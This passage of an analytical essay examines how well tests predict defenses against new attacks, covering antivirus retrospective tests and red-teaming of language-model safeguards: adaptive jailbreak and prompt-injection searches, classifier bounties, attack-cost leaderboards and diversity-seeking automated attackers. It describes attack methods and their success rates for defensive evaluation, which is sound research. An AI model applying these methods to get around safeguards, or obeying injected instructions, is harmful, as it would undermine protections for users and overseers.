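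AV-Comparatives did this for years in what it called retrospective tests. In the spring 2009 round, described in Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009), the testers froze 16 products in early February and tested them on malware from the following weeks. Avira detected the most malware by some margin, but the testers lowered its rating for false positives. In the next round, the products scanned over 23,000 samples collected in one week in August. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) reports that eight of the 16 received the highest rating.

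Later rounds also ran the malware, because some products recognize a malicious program only by what it does. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2012* (2012) froze the products on March 1 and used 4,138 new variants that appeared around March 2. The 2014 round used 1,200 widespread samples, and AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2015) used 1,463.

No vendor could tune a frozen product to malware that didn't exist yet, so these tests are cleaner than any made by splitting an old archive. But the gap between freezing and testing was short, about a day in 2012, and much of the malware that appears within a day is probably a new version of something familiar. The tests were good evidence of how well products protected users in the hours or days before an update arrived, but weaker evidence of how they would handle new classes of attack.

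The testers also kept the products offline. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) justifies this by arguing that even a product with hourly or cloud updates leaves users unprotected for a time, and that the test measures protection during that time. A product that normally checks suspicious files with its vendor's servers loses part of its defense offline, so the result understates the protection a connected user gets. AV-Comparatives' list of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* ends with the 2015 round. Its 2026 malware test uses up-to-date products and malware about a month old, so it does not measure the same thing.

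### Jailbreaks before and after a cutoff

The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which studies published attacks to test the idea that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques.

The researchers gathered 32 papers on jailbreaks from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated pipeline compared plain harmful requests with their jailbreak versions and extracted 16,901 "skills", the individual tricks used to disguise the requests. For example, two quite different attacks both present a request as academic work. The researchers then compressed the skills from attacks before August 15, 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, which they call primitives, and used language models to write a readable description of each.

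*Adversarial Déjà Vu* used skills from the later attacks as the test, looking for a small weighted combination of primitives that would reproduce each skill. The combinations needed about five to seven primitives on average. The paper also scored how well they explained the new skills. This score rose as the dictionary was built from more attacks, then leveled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, which the paper interprets as a sign of diminishing novelty.

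The team then used the dictionary for defense by training models on harmful requests disguised with several primitives at once, such as a request for working program code combined with a story that invokes authority. On two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, this reduced harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while over-refusal stayed low. One of the trained models did better than OpenAI's o4-mini on most attack families at a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more skills and adding more training examples both mattered, and training on deeper combinations helped against more complicated attacks.

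The training results are better evidence for the theory than the plateau is, because a model trained on combinations of old skills could have failed against the later attacks but didn't. However, other researchers had designed those attacks against other models, so the result doesn't show how the defense would fare against someone trying to break that specific defense.

The inference that novelty is running out is weaker, because it depends on how abstractly the language models describe a skill. At a general enough level, almost any new trick is a mixture of old ones, such as hiding the purpose of a request and changing its format. The need for five to seven primitives per skill is also ambiguous. The new skill could be a true combination of old ones, or it could have no close match in the dictionary, so that several entries together only roughly approximate it. Telling these apart would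 require knowing how badly the dictionary does on a skill that is truly new.

An attack made entirely of familiar parts can also defeat a defense. None of the steps in making a ScreenSpoof fingerprint was new, yet more than half of these fakes got past a detector that caught nearly all ordinary fakes. Even if every future jailbreak recombines familiar parts, some may use combinations that no defender has trained against.

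Published attacks are also a selective sample of possible ones. Researchers build on each other's papers and stop looking once a method works, so they may keep reusing the same few hundred skills while they still work. A plateau could then reflect how people search. If defenses trained on the dictionary became common, attackers would have a new reason to look for methods outside it.

Finally, the test covers only about three months, from the August cutoff to the last papers in November. Drebin's AUT was 0.75 in the first three months after training but averaged 0.39 two years later, a drop that a three-month test would have done little to predict.

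## Testing with attackers who adapt to the defense

The malware in a time-ordered test comes from real attackers, but most of them weren't trying to get past the detector under test, which often didn't exist yet. Attackers who face a deployed defense can try an attack, see the result and try again, and testers do the same in an adaptive evaluation.

### Fixed attacks and fitted attacks

A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks that somebody made before, and without regard to, the defense under test. The tester runs the attacks and counts the successes. An adaptive attacker uses the results to make better attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe this as a loop:

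1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Run them against the defended system and score how close each one came to succeeding.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Use them to improve the next proposals, and return to step 1.

Because the scores come from the defense itself, the loop moves toward inputs that this defense handles badly, even if nobody has written such inputs before. The tester doesn't have to think of the successful attack in advance, only to recognize it. But the loop can find only the kinds of attack it can generate, so a program that adjusts pixels will never find an attack that involves printing a face on a T-shirt.

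### The precedent of altered images

Researchers learned the value of adaptive attacks from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In a common version, the attacker may change each pixel value in an image by at most 8/255 of its range. A program calculates how the classifier's output responds to small changes in the pixels, alters the image slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and repeats.

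Many defenses looked strong until someone adapted an attack to them. One defense added a second network to detect altered images, but an attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools both networks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke defenses published at leading conferences.

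Training a classifier on altered images also failed when the alterations were weak or computed in advance. It gave meaningful protection only when the training program kept computing new alterations against the current version of the classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that even the problem of small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

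Programs that need little compute can attack image models by making tiny changes to an image, and they find successful attacks far better than people do. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so similar programs work less well on prompts, and skilled people still often beat them.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of search

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers of language-model defenses had overlooked these lessons and were testing with old attack prompts or weak searches for new ones. They chose 12 defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked two with jailbreaks and ten with prompt injections. Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter inputs or outputs, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

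The team used four kinds of search. The first adapts the pixel method to text, and they applied it to only one defense because they consider it unreliable. The second is reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets five tries per session and training makes it more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per test case. The fourth was an online contest in which more than 500 people competed on 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes.

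The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of harmful goals against RPO, which adds a protective text to the prompt, and on all of them against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% in a static test and 96% under the evolutionary search.

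The table compares that search with a static test that used one standard attack template. Each figure is the share of test cases in which an AI assistant carried out an instruction planted in material it was reading.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
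| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate in the static test was 0% with every defense and with no defense, so the test could not distinguish a useful defense from a useless one. In the adaptive test, Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the text, lowered the success rate on that model from 75% to 47%, while Protect AI's filter did not lower it at all. PIGuard, another filter, gave the most protection on Gemini, but the assistant then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

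Nasr and colleagues also compared human contestants with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search, which ran only once per scenario, succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario. Because the contestants' results are pooled, they don't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

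Individual attempts usually failed. Contestants still produced 69 successful attacks against MELON, even though no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any of six model settings.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment can prove a defense robust. An evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after the testers have tried as hard as possible. Herley's asymmetry leads to the same conclusion.

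Most of these attacks were new texts of known kinds. The team deliberately relied on existing ideas, and the same types of attack worked with and without the defenses that add instructions to the prompt. The study is therefore strong evidence that these defenses were weak even against known classes. Surviving the same searches would be much weaker evidence that a defense could stop a class of attack nobody has thought of.

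### The bounties on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published details of several campaigns in which the attackers mostly failed. For the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The participants learned how the system was built and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

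Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The program paid out $95,000 and received 113 reports, but no report answered all ten questions. One initially seemed to, but it depended on a bug that let some text through after the output filter had raised an alarm. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five.

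This test used the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version, which was built to block requests about chemical weapons and added few refusals, was tested automatically instead. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Because the thousands of hours of failed attacks were on the prototype, they are only indirect evidence about a version that ordinary customers could use.

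Cunningham and colleagues later reported red teaming of more practical systems, whose classifiers were set to flag about 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Participants now tried to get eight questions answered. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five, and as a universal jailbreak if it got the system to answer all eight.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
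|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program |

At the first-generation system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two is weak evidence of improvement. At the same rate, they would have found about eleven in the two-stage version, so finding five there is somewhat better evidence. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on a final system, which also uses the model's internal activations, without finding a universal jailbreak.

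Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the newly found kinds of disguise to difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

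McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, argue that a time-limited red-teaming exercise "could severely overestimate system security." They built a defense in which one classifier screens requests to a language model and another screens its answers. On a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, the strongest standard attack they tried succeeded on 0% of the requests. An attack they designed for layered defenses succeeded on 71%. A version developed on a substitute system, without contact with the target, succeeded on 33%.

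Their experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers would fail in the same way, since those are different models with different training. But Cunningham and colleagues support the objection when they disclose that expert red teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty program found none partly because of who took part and what tools they used.

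### What counts as a successful attack

Testers may disagree about whether an apparently successful attack was real. Sharma and colleagues found that their highest-scoring participants had mainly exploited the grading system rather than the defense. Some answers earned points just for being long, and the researchers suspect the scores overstate how much those answers would help anyone.

When an attack alters an image, a computer can check whether the classifier mislabeled it and whether the changes stayed within the limit. Rando and colleagues point out that language models have no comparable limit on what an attacker may type, and that there is no exact definition of a harmful answer. Testers often use another language model as a judge, but a judge can mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, and an attack can fool the judge as well as the defense. In the extreme case, a defense that used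 the same judge as its filter would get a perfect score, because it would block every answer the judge counts as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to guard against such problems.

In malware evasion contests, entrants modify malicious programs until a detector lets them through. A modified program is a valid attack only if it still does its damage, so organizers need to run it and compare its behavior with the original's. No general procedure can determine whether two programs will always behave alike, and a program may act differently in a test environment than on a victim's computer. Still, it is easier to determine what a program does than whether a paragraph about chemistry is harmful.

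A fingerprint attack is valid only if someone can present it to the scanner, the detector accepts it as a live finger, and it matches the victim's print. At LivDet 2025, Orrù and colleagues ran an adversarial track that measured only whether the detector accepted the attack. They digitally altered images of fake fingers instead of making new fakes. They treated the competing programs as unknown, so they trained a substitute detector on fingerprints from LivDet 2015 and computed small changes that would make the substitute accept the fakes. They then ran the altered images through the three competing programs.

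On one set of ScreenSpoof fakes, the changes raised jiiov's miss rate from 49% to 79% but lowered UNIFESP's from 17% to 1%. Orrù and colleagues call UNIFESP the most robust of the three programs and suggest that its design differs too much from the substitute's for the changes to work against it. But an attack that makes fakes easier to catch is a poor test of robustness, and an attack fitted to UNIFESP might work much better.

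The third program, Derm C, missed 52% of another set of ScreenSpoof fakes before the changes and none afterward. Orrù and colleagues say such drops occur because the program can't read many of the altered images, which amounts to rejecting them. On fakes made of Elmer's glue, the share it couldn't read rose from 7% to 88%. But on the ScreenSpoof set, that share rose only from 19% to 33%, too little to explain the whole drop. The organizers describe their attacks as relatively naive and expect that more sophisticated ones could do much more damage.

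### Putting a price on an attack

Nasr and colleagues assumed, as security researchers usually do, that attackers have large amounts of computing power. Their successful attacks didn't need unlimited resources, though. When the evolutionary search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the defense and the model. A critic could object that real attackers have limited budgets, and that a defense can be useful even if a wealthy laboratory can break it. For these defenses, the low query counts answer that objection more directly than the reply Nasr and colleagues give, which is that they wanted to know whether the defenses work, not how hard they are to break. They add that a defense isn't secure in the way that good encryption is if it can be broken with a day's computing on a cluster of ordinary processors.

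The objection is stronger when a defense takes hundreds of thousands of queries to break. Some operators try to ban malicious users, so an attacker who sends that many suspicious requests may lose access long before finding a jailbreak. A red-team exercise that lets participants keep trying doesn't measure this protection. For such defenses, how much effort an attack takes is more informative than whether anyone can eventually break them.

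The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards by how long it takes experts. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined, so all of them would fail a pass-or-fail test. The report compares two leading models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier model and over 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. Testers used a publicly known weakness to break the earlier model but needed a new jailbreak for the later one.

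The improvement was uneven. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI needed 5 hours to get past defenses against biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defenses. It found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) express the effort in dollars. They split known jailbreaks into 67 components, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. In July 2026, they tested four recent models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, four involving weapons and one cyberattacks.

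| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The experts found many more jailbreaks than random search did, and their attacks were more reliable, but they didn't reveal a different kind of weakness. Both methods tended to succeed most often on the same models and fields, with a correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two weaker models and the five fields.

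These prices are more informative than two passes and two failures, but they come from static attacks. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, and the experts did not tailor their combinations to any one model. The $14,000 is an estimated minimum for an attacker who searches at random with this toolkit. Someone with a better method might pay far less. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the leaderboard, says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the result is "not a certificate of safety."

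Finding a jailbreak can also take far more effort than using it. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Nor does the effort needed to find a jailbreak show how much harm it makes possible. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark for the outcomes and impact of jailbreaks.

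A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defense, because an attacker could repeat it. No experiment can set a lower limit that holds for every method, because an undiscovered method might take less effort. Measuring effort is therefore a good way to compare defenses against known methods, but it is no better than a pass-or-fail test for estimating how much effort an unknown attack would take.

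### How long a failed attack counts

If a serious campaign fails, we learn that a particular group, with its own skills, tools, access and rewards, did not find the kind of attack the organizers were looking for. We can reasonably expect similar attackers to have trouble too. How far the result applies to different attackers depends on how varied the group's attempts were and on what we can infer statistically from zero successes.

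The evidence also goes out of date. Companies often update their models without announcing it, as Rando and colleagues note, so a published result may describe a version that no longer exists. New attack methods can make an old result less relevant even if the system stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues published their results in January 2026. On February 17, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test campaign that didn't include this technique gives little indication of how well a defense would resist it.

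A model's defenses can fail within days of release. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on July 1, after Anthropic addressed the problem.

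Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in the model in mid-July, but they tested it after the repair. If they had run the same attacks in early June, they might still have missed the jailbreak that the repair fixed, because their fixed set of components would have included it only by luck.

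## How varied a red team's attacks are

A red team's failure to break a defense is stronger evidence for the defense if the attacks varied. If a defense blocks 1,000 role-play prompts, the result is a precise estimate of how well it handles role-play, which is only one attack class. Testing it against fifty attacks, each of a different kind, gives only a rough idea of how it handles each kind but a much better idea of how it would handle unseen kinds.

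Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people from one household. If the results of any two attacks of the same kind have a correlation of ρ, then *n* attacks of that kind carry as much information about attacks in general as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent attacks. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand role-play prompts are worth about two independent attacks, while fifty attacks of unrelated kinds are worth fifty. Even the fifty support conclusions only about the range of attacks that the red team drew from, and an unknown class may lie outside it.

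### Why successful attackers repeat themselves

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, rewarding it for each success. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains why such an attacker becomes repetitive. Once it finds a few prompts that work, training makes those prompts more likely, and the reward is no higher for a different prompt that works equally well.

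Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed this process in three training runs. The attacking model wrote 16 prompts for each harmful request and trained on the results, while the defending model trained on the successful attacks. Over 24 updates, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while its prompts for a given request became 37% to 39% less varied in meaning.

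The mix of techniques changed too. Before training, none of the attacker's 20 successes presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, but 63% did in the last three rounds of training. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a developer who checked only early would have missed the drop.

### Four measures of variety

Tava measured spread with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* attacks, the average distance is

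D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · the sum, over all pairs of attacks, of (1 − cosine similarity).

Overlap in wording is a cruder measure. For each prompt, a program computes roughly what share of its short word sequences also occur in the other prompts, then averages the results. The usual version, self-BLEU, is near 1 for a set of near-copies.

Researchers can also sort attacks into a grid by kind of harm and style of attack, and count the cells that contain at least one attack. Or they can take a list of known techniques and report how many they tried. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a benchmark with 19 attack methods and 342 test samples in 12 categories of risk.

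These measures can disagree about the same attacks. Suppose set A has four role-play prompts, about forgery, burglary, fraud and hacking. Set B has four prompts about forgery that use role-play, translation, misspelling and a false claim of authority. Embeddings often reflect a prompt's subject more than its technique, so suppose the embedding distances for the six pairs of prompts are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 in set A, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 in set B.

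| Measure | Set A | Set B | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Techniques tried, from a list of four | 1 | 4 | B |
| Cells filled in a four-by-four grid of risk and style | 4 | 4 | Neither |

Set A is better for finding a subject the defense fails to cover, and set B for finding a disguise that gets past it. Someone worried about unknown classes of jailbreak should usually prefer set B, even though its average embedding distance is lower.

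Similar disagreements between measures have occurred with real attackers. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found that some attackers whose prompts had a high average distance from each other still concentrated on a few kinds of harm. Three sample prompts from one attacker all asked, in slightly different words, how to find out where somebody lives. Yun and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how often two prompts fall into different categories of harm. This measure would expose the repetition in their example but would give set B a score of zero.

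Attack length also affects measured variety. Tava found that longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, and training made the attacks longer. Comparing only attacks of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%.

### Rewarding new attacks

Hong and colleagues addressed repetition by adding rewards for novelty, a method they call curiosity-driven red teaming. Their attacker received a higher reward for a prompt whose wording and embedding differed from those of its earlier prompts, so the reward for a successful prompt shrank each time the attacker reused it. The method found 196 prompts that drew toxic answers, as judged by an automatic classifier, from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid them.

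Some of those successes look like mistakes by the classifier. It rated one answer 94% likely to be toxic, apparently because the model had told the user that becoming a doctor wasn't realistic for a language model. An attacker rewarded for novelty can find many different classifier errors instead of different weaknesses in the target. *DiveR-CT* (2024) also reports that novelty rewards based on past prompts encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

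Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid instead. Their archive has ten categories of risk and ten attack styles, and each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell as the destination, favoring cells with weak attacks.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the destination's risk and style, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
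3. Send the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have a judge model compare the answer with the one drawn by the prompt already in that cell, and keep the prompt that drew the more harmful answer.

A prompt can replace only another prompt in the same cell, so a very effective role-play prompt can't replace a weaker one that relies on misspelling. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Without the similarity check in step 2, 99% worked, but they were less varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search filled many cells by reusing effective prompts.

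In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first have a language model generate many goals, then have an attacker make a series of attempts at each one. The attacker's reward multiplies scores for success, brevity and difference from earlier attempts. On the first attempt, a score for similarity to an example prompt replaces the difference score, which helps keep attacks on different goals distinct.

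In one version, they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal before computing the difference, so the attacker had to change its style or tactics to earn the reward. The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker | Success rate | Average distance | Average distance in style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
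| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Series of attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Series of attempts, reward for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity-driven attacks scored as more varied than those trained only for success, but Beutel and colleagues found them "fairly uniform to the human eye." Beutel and colleagues measured their own attackers' success with a general detector of unsafe content. When they checked whether the attacks had achieved their specific goals, the two attackers that made a series of attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, so the variety of the goals overstates the variety of what the attackers achieved.

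More recent methods find more kinds of attack with less loss of success. Yun and colleagues periodically train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then restart the attacker. Old attacks stop earning rewards, so the attacker has to look for new ones. This added only about 6% to the training time, and variety leveled off after five rounds. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a grid of risks and styles, and reports covering 27.63% more of the grid than earlier methods. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) removes duplicate attacks from the attacker's training data.

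*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with half the reward of another should then appear half as often, instead of disappearing. The paper counts distinct attacks by grouping successful prompts whose embeddings are similar. Among 1,024 prompts, its method produced 134 distinct attacks with a 93% success rate, while a standard method that rewards success produced three with a 92% success rate.

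*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety only in attacks that already work well, so the attacker gains nothing from unusual prompts that fail. It found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. Its attacks succeeded within ten tries on 71% of harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, which the attacker hadn't trained on.

### Variety only where the designer looked

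All of these methods vary attacks along dimensions that somebody chose beforehand. A Rainbow Teaming archive with ten styles can be full while an eleventh style goes untried, because the archive has no cell for it. Likewise, a full grid of fingerprint casting materials and scanners would have had no cell for ScreenSpoof's new kind of mold.

Embeddings don't need a list of categories, but the model that computes them has learned which differences between texts to represent. Two prompts that use different tricks in similar words may be close together, and adding irrelevant text can move a prompt further away without changing the attack. Beutel and colleagues penalized long prompts because their attacker had learned to appear more varied by adding such text.

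Tava's labels show how a measure can hide a new kind of attack. A program compared each successful attack with descriptions of seven families and labeled it "Other" if none was similar enough. It assigned each of the 5,616 successes from the last three rounds to one of the seven families. It would probably have labeled a new trick inside a story as hypothetical framing.

### Who and what goes into the test

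People can vary their attacks along dimensions that a program's designer left out. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023), based on interviews with 28 people who attack language models, groups their techniques into strategies of language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fiction and trickery. Their motives included curiosity, fun and concern about the models, as well as professional and social reasons. Someone who attacks a model for fun has a reason to try an odd idea that will probably fail, while a program rewarded only for success doesn't. A bounty that pays only for success may discourage people from trying such ideas.

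Whether people or programs do better depends on how much time each gets. Nasr and colleagues' contestants, as a group, did better than an automated search, but in a small pilot that Hong and colleagues ran with Llama 2, the program did better. Sixteen participants, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, wrote 100 prompts in five-minute sessions, and none of the answers scored above the classifier's threshold for toxicity. The program had far more attempts, and the participants were presumably trying to get answers that a person would find offensive, not ones that would confuse the classifier.

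A team's knowledge should also matter. A chemist may recognize a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others, while a jailbreak specialist knows more ways to disguise the question. A team that works only in English may miss weaknesses in other languages. Xu and colleagues include poor handling of some languages among the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. But a mixed team adds little variety if everyone starts from the same published jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues observe that most existing attacks still rely on strategies designed by people, which often recycle fixed patterns.

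Biometric laboratories have the most direct control over how varied their attacks are. LivDet's organizers, for example, can pick materials that differ from the training data. But each new material takes work, so the number of spoof types stays small. Recruiting more volunteers adds fingerprints but doesn't increase the number of spoof types.

Malware testers, by contrast, can collect thousands of files that attackers have already made, but the attackers decide how varied the collection is. AV-Comparatives' 10,000 malicious files represent fewer than 10,000 independent attacks, since a large malware family can contribute many similar files. Testers could limit the number from each family or report the worst result for any family, as ISO/IEC's standard does for spoof types, but neither step would add a family that nobody has collected.

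### Does variety predict robustness?

The decisive question is whether a defense that survives a more varied red team is also more likely to stop an attack class the team didn't try. Several studies are relevant, but they vary the attacks used to train a defense rather than those used to test it.

Kwon and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, each to refuse prompts from one attack method, then attacked each copy with prompts from other methods. The table shows how often prompts from Stable-GFlowNet, their own method, succeeded against each copy.

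| Source of the training attacks | Distinct attacks among 1,024 prompts | Success of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts after training |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, which Stable-GFlowNet builds on | 18 | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 56.3% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.8% |

The copy trained on the most varied attacks did best. It also let through less than 1% of the prompts from every other method, including GFlowNet, which had succeeded 94% of the time before training. But among the other three copies, the one trained on the fewest distinct attacks did best. GFlowNet's attacks probably helped because the two methods are closely related, just as training on flat prints helps a face detector recognize curved ones. Most of Jailbreak-R1's prompts had failed against the original model, so they may have contained less information about its weaknesses. Similarity to the new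 attack and success against the target may both matter more than the number of distinct attacks.

Yun and colleagues found a similar advantage for their more varied attacker. Its prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet's attacks, while GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on their attacker's prompts. That model did about as well as it had before training on six general benchmarks, but these don't measure whether a model refuses harmless questions. One of their attacker's sample prompts asks whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race. A model that learns to refuse such questions may be refusing more questions of every kind on sensitive subjects.

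A model trained on varied attacks can also remain vulnerable to new attacks of the same kinds. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the prompts from 12 Rainbow Teaming archives. The success rate of prompts from three withheld archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, and PAIR's, a different attack program, fell from 14% to zero. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded. These prompts covered the same 100 combinations of risk and style as the training prompts, so the training hadn't fully protected the model even against those combinations.

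None of these studies settles the question. In a direct test, two red teams would attack the same several dozen defenses, with the same number of attempts on each. One team would be told to vary its methods and the other only to succeed. Researchers would then attack every defense with a class of attack that neither team had used and compare how well each team's results predicted the outcome. They would have to repeat this with many such classes, because any one class might resemble an attack that one of the teams had tried.

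## Estimating the attacks that have not been found

Statisticians often estimate things nobody has observed, such as the number of insect species still undiscovered in a forest. Testers can use similar methods to estimate what a search for attacks missed, based on the record of that search. Every such estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones in some way, and attackers have good reason to break that assumption.

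### When every attack fails

Suppose a defense stops all *n* attacks in a test. If each attack independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3. This is called the rule of three. After 300 failed attacks, for example, the bound is about 1%.

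The rule suits Timm and colleagues' test of jailbreak components well, because they drew 1,000 combinations at random and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The bound is therefore 0.3%. The components can form more than 100 million combinations, so the result is consistent with 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them (0.3% of 100 million).

The rule also requires the trials to be independent. The thousand role-play prompts in the earlier example count as only about two independent attacks. The approximation is inaccurate for *n* = 2, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper bound of 78%.

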